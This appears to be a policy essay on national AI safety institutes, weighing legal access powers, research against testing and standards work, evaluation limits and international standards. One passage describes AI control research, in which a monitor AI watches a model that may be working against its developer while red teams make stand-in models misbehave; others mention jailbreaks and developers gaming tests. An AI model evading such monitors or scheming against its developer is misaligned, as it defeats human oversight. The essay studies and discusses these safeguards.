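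On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns protecting essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The changes might cover reporting near misses, investigating AI incidents and the risk of losing control of AI systems. A week later the government tabled an amendment.

Accounts of that amendment differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith reads it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier because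 an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it.

Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would be an awkward substitute for the access power that Ada wants. It would apply once an essential service uses a model, which normally happens after release. It might let officials investigate a developer whose products are already in British power stations, but it would not clearly entitle the UK institute to see every frontier model before launch. Its scope would depend heavily on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

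A month after the government tabled the clause, the committee still counted statutory access and the power to halt deployment among the UK's gaps. Cavanaugh and Camilleri said the institute's way of working, which relies on early access, had been under threat. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, then wrote to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair the Commons select committees, in a letter dated 30 November (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, Burnham, 2026). A letter cannot create a legal power, so only Parliament could require developers to hand over their models.

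## Whether research takes capacity from testing and standards

Legal powers would affect which models the UK institute could test, but its managers would still have to divide their specialists' time among research, testing and standards, which all need the same people.

Some research is hard to separate from testing. In 2024 the UK institute called the testing of advanced AI "a nascent science" with almost no established standards of good practice, and said it did not aim to declare any system "safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) quotes this statement and supports it with two reasons. A model may answer the same question differently when a tester rephrases it, so a change of wording can turn a pass into a fail. A tester who finds one way past a safeguard has shown only the minimum that a determined attacker could do. Making such results dependable takes research,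 and the people who run the tests know best where the tests go wrong.

### Research on remedies

A dependable test may show that a model helps people build weapons, but not how to prevent it. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore also researches remedies and pays others to do so. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warns that models' abilities are quickly outgrowing the available protections.

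Part of this work aims to stop people misusing models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor conversations, restrict who has access and fix faults quickly. Those defences are largely unavailable once anyone can download the model. Researchers then need protections that users can't remove by retraining the model, or ways for society to cope with the misuse.

Researchers who study "control" design precautions in case a model is working against its developer. One such precaution is a second AI system that watches the first and refers suspicious actions to a person. The researchers then simulate the setting where the model would work, have a team make a stand-in model misbehave, and see how much of the misbehavior gets past the precautions. Much of this research is building realistic tests. The institute also supports alignment research because it expects control methods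 to become unreliable when models are too capable for human auditors to follow.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

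The letter's warning that safety techniques need more work fits the institute's earlier tests, which found every model tested vulnerable to jailbreaks. Still, an institute that researches these techniques has an interest in saying so. The letter is a good argument for more research on remedies, but a weaker one for the institute doing it, because universities and developers can do some of it too.

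### Doing research and paying for it

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They want it to concentrate on work where it adds something unique, and advise against becoming a research funder or leading the public sector's adoption of AI.

Yet they also want the institute to take on more research, on subjects such as verification (ways of checking what AI developers are doing without relying on their word) and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute would work on one or more such subjects with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, helping to choose priorities and lending ARIA its technical teams.

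If staff time is the constraint, this advice is partly mistaken, because a grant uses less of it than lending a team does. A grant to a university pays for other people's work, and the institute only has to choose the project and follow its progress. A team on loan to ARIA can't test new models during the loan. The better reason for caution about grants is that other public bodies already know how to distribute research money. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports a suggestion from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that public funders and AI companies should both pay for the science of evaluation. The UK institute could tell them which problems its testers can't solve.

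The AI Security Institute already funds outside research. Its Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. Before new money arrived in October 2026, the institute put its funding at £66 million a year, its technical staff at more than 100 and its research grants at more than £15 million in total. Grants of £15 million would take 23% of the budget if they were all paid in one year, or about 8% a year if they were spread over three. The true share may be lower, because the institute describes itself as "mobilizing" the money, which could include contributions from other funders.

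The October funding makes it less likely that grants are displacing tests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It does not specify how many years the money must cover or how much each activity will get.

If research were displacing testing, the institute would probably be testing fewer models or testing them less thoroughly. It had tested 16 models after one year and more than 30 after two, so it covered about as many in the second year as in the first. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. These figures show no sign of displacement, but they can't rule it out because they don't measure how thorough the tests were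 or how the technical staff divided their time. A breakdown of staff hours would be more informative than any of the budget figures.

The trade-off between research and work on testing and standards is much sharper for the US institute than for the UK one. The UK institute's grants alone total nearly twice the US institute's annual budget of $10 million. In 2024, when the US institute had around a dozen people, a research project that occupied three of them would have taken about a quarter of its staff.

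### What model tests leave out

More staff time for testing would not necessarily produce better evidence of safety. For *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the research on evaluations and interviewed 16 experts around the start of 2024. Four worked for AI developers, four for independent evaluators, and eight in universities and civil society. Ada concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that a model, or a product built on it, is safe. The interviewees were few, and the models they had in mind are now old. But most of the problems they described come from the way testing works, so newer models have not removed them.

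Developers can game tests by training their models on publicly available questions or by reporting only the tests that suit them. Ada compares this with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles carried software for cheating emissions tests. Governments can keep their questions secret, as the UK institute does with details of its methods, but outsiders then can't check whether the tests are any good. Governments also need enough expertise of their own to write the questions.

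Ada had already warned in *Safety first?* that the version of a model people use may differ from the one the institute tested. Customers can often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and a developer may release a new version before the testers have finished.

The interviewees also found it hard to tell what a score means outside the laboratory. The harm a product does depends on who uses it, what its interface encourages them to do, and which other tools the model can operate. Ada found very few direct tests of whether people trust AI systems too much. One proposed test would study people who use a model to help choose between job candidates. Researchers would measure how much the model's scores changed the hiring decision when the model was right and when it was wrong, which they could not learn by testing the model alone.

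Ada therefore wants evaluators to design tests for the needs of particular regulators. One interviewee pointed out that regulators of aircraft, nuclear power and healthcare look at how people will use a technology and test for the dangers that could arise from that use. This makes testing manageable, because a health regulator can list many of the ways a program that advises patients might hurt them.

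Tests of this kind help less with the dangers the UK institute has studied most. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon is not using a medical or financial product, and no sector regulator will have approved the use in advance. Tests of the underlying model still matter for these dangers, despite their faults. Ada also thinks present evaluations work better for exploring risks or investigating a particular suspicion than for deciding whether a company may sell a model. An institute that advises the government mostly needs evaluations for the first two purposes.

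Testing products would also take far more staff than research on evaluation methods, because one model may lie behind hundreds of applications. The UK institute could not test them all, so it would make sense for it to develop the methods and train regulators to use them. Limited staff also makes it harder to address the complaint, which Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024, that the first institutes focused too narrowly. The UK institute has since widened its research to include how AI influences people's views and how society can become more resilient, and while these subjects may be worthwhile, each needs its own specialists.

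### Putting standards first

Specialists can also spend their time writing standards for testing, so that other people can do more of it. Fort, who also worked on the report by Araujo and colleagues, argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) that the institutes are well suited to this because they combine technical skill with government authority, already work with one another, and can bring a country's companies and researchers together.

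The main international standards on AI come from a joint committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations agree on the text by consensus. Fort finds the process slow, and the committee usually revises a standard only every five years, which is a long time in AI. Most members come from general standards organisations and lack deep knowledge of AI. They rely on advice from people in their own countries, which gives industry a chance to shape the standards.

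Fort compares three ways for the institutes to get involved, which could operate side by side.

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the mostly US-allied signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
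| The ISO/IEC committee, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work inside |

The first arrangement would give the institutes the most influence, but it would also require the most of them. Fort accepts that most would need wider mandates, more staff and more knowledge of how standards are made. The UK institute had left official standards to others, but the Treasury's new money for "technical standards" suggests this is changing. Fort also assumed that these governments were reasonably aligned, an assumption that looks weaker since the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold models from the UK institute.

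The ISO/IEC committee would be the easiest place to start, because it already exists. Each country has a single representative body on it, so an institute would advise that body or put forward an expert for a working group. This would take less staff time than writing standards from scratch, and it would include countries that have no institute. However, an institute's best advice might go into a document that is out of date soon after publication.

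All three arrangements depend on research. Fort adopts the view that standards help governance by making measurements consistent. That view comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that joined the US institute's consortium of outside organisations. But consistent measurements can still be wrong. If testers do not yet know how to measure whether a model will resist human control, a standard would only make them all use the same poor method. NIST's plan for AI standards separates subjects that are ready, such as shared testing practices and plans for responding to incidents, from those that need more science first. It puts methods for understanding how models work inside in the second group, although Fort suggests them as a suitable subject for the ISO/IEC committee.

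Standards also have to be public, but Ada's evidence on gaming is a reason to keep tests secret. Exam boards solve the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. An institute could likewise publish how to build, run and score a test of biological knowledge without revealing the questions.

The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that, with steady government support, Inspect could become the usual tool for companies, non-profits and public bodies. They also propose that the institute help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses organisations that test and certify products, would then certify the firms that met them.

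Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan would let many more people do routine testing, which over time could free the institute's specialists for harder problems. But it also aims to help British firms win contracts in a growing market, and an institute that promoted those firms would find it awkward to set demanding requirements for them. Ada's interviewees warned that evaluators who depend on repeat business from developers have a reason to soften their findings. Certification would have to cover the firms' independence as well as their technical skill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that the proposal goes beyond the institute's present remit and would need a political decision.

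### Duplication and national specialisation

Some critics doubt that the institutes should do so much testing and standards work, because standards bodies already exist and several governments may be paying to run similar tests on the same models. By August 2024 the ISO/IEC committee had published 31 AI standards and was preparing another 35. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with a body like the UK institute.

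AI safety institutes can supply what existing standards bodies lack. Araujo and colleagues expect them to contribute work, expertise and money to those bodies, which would make the standards process faster and better. According to Fort, standards bodies in 2024 had mostly worked on terminology and on AI in general, with less attention to frontier models. An institute would therefore fill a gap by drafting a method for testing frontier models, whereas setting up a rival committee on AI terminology would duplicate existing work.

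Repeating tests is sometimes useful. A model's answers can depend on how a tester words the question, so a result is more believable when a second team gets it too. A second team may also find a weakness that the first one missed. But the benefit shrinks with each repetition, and every institute that wants early access asks the developer for engineers, special accounts and time before a launch. Ten separate requests would give developers a good excuse to refuse most of them.

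Countries could avoid much of this by specialising. Japan set an early example by deciding that its institute would leave research and development to others, though that decision didn't give the institute a speciality. Language is a more promising basis for specialising. One of Ada's interviewees said that tests written in the US can miss what counts as harmful or biased in other cultures, and Ada found that models are more likely to behave unsafely in languages that are rare in their training data. A Japanese institute could test models in Japanese much better than a British or American one could, and its results would be new to the other institutes.

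Specialisation works only if governments share what they learn. The US institute has reportedly been under orders since June 2026 to stop publishing reports on leading models, so a country that had left all its cyber-risk testing to the Americans would now know less about those risks. Smaller institutes can reasonably leave most research to others and borrow tools such as Inspect, but each needs a few people who can run important tests themselves and judge others' results.
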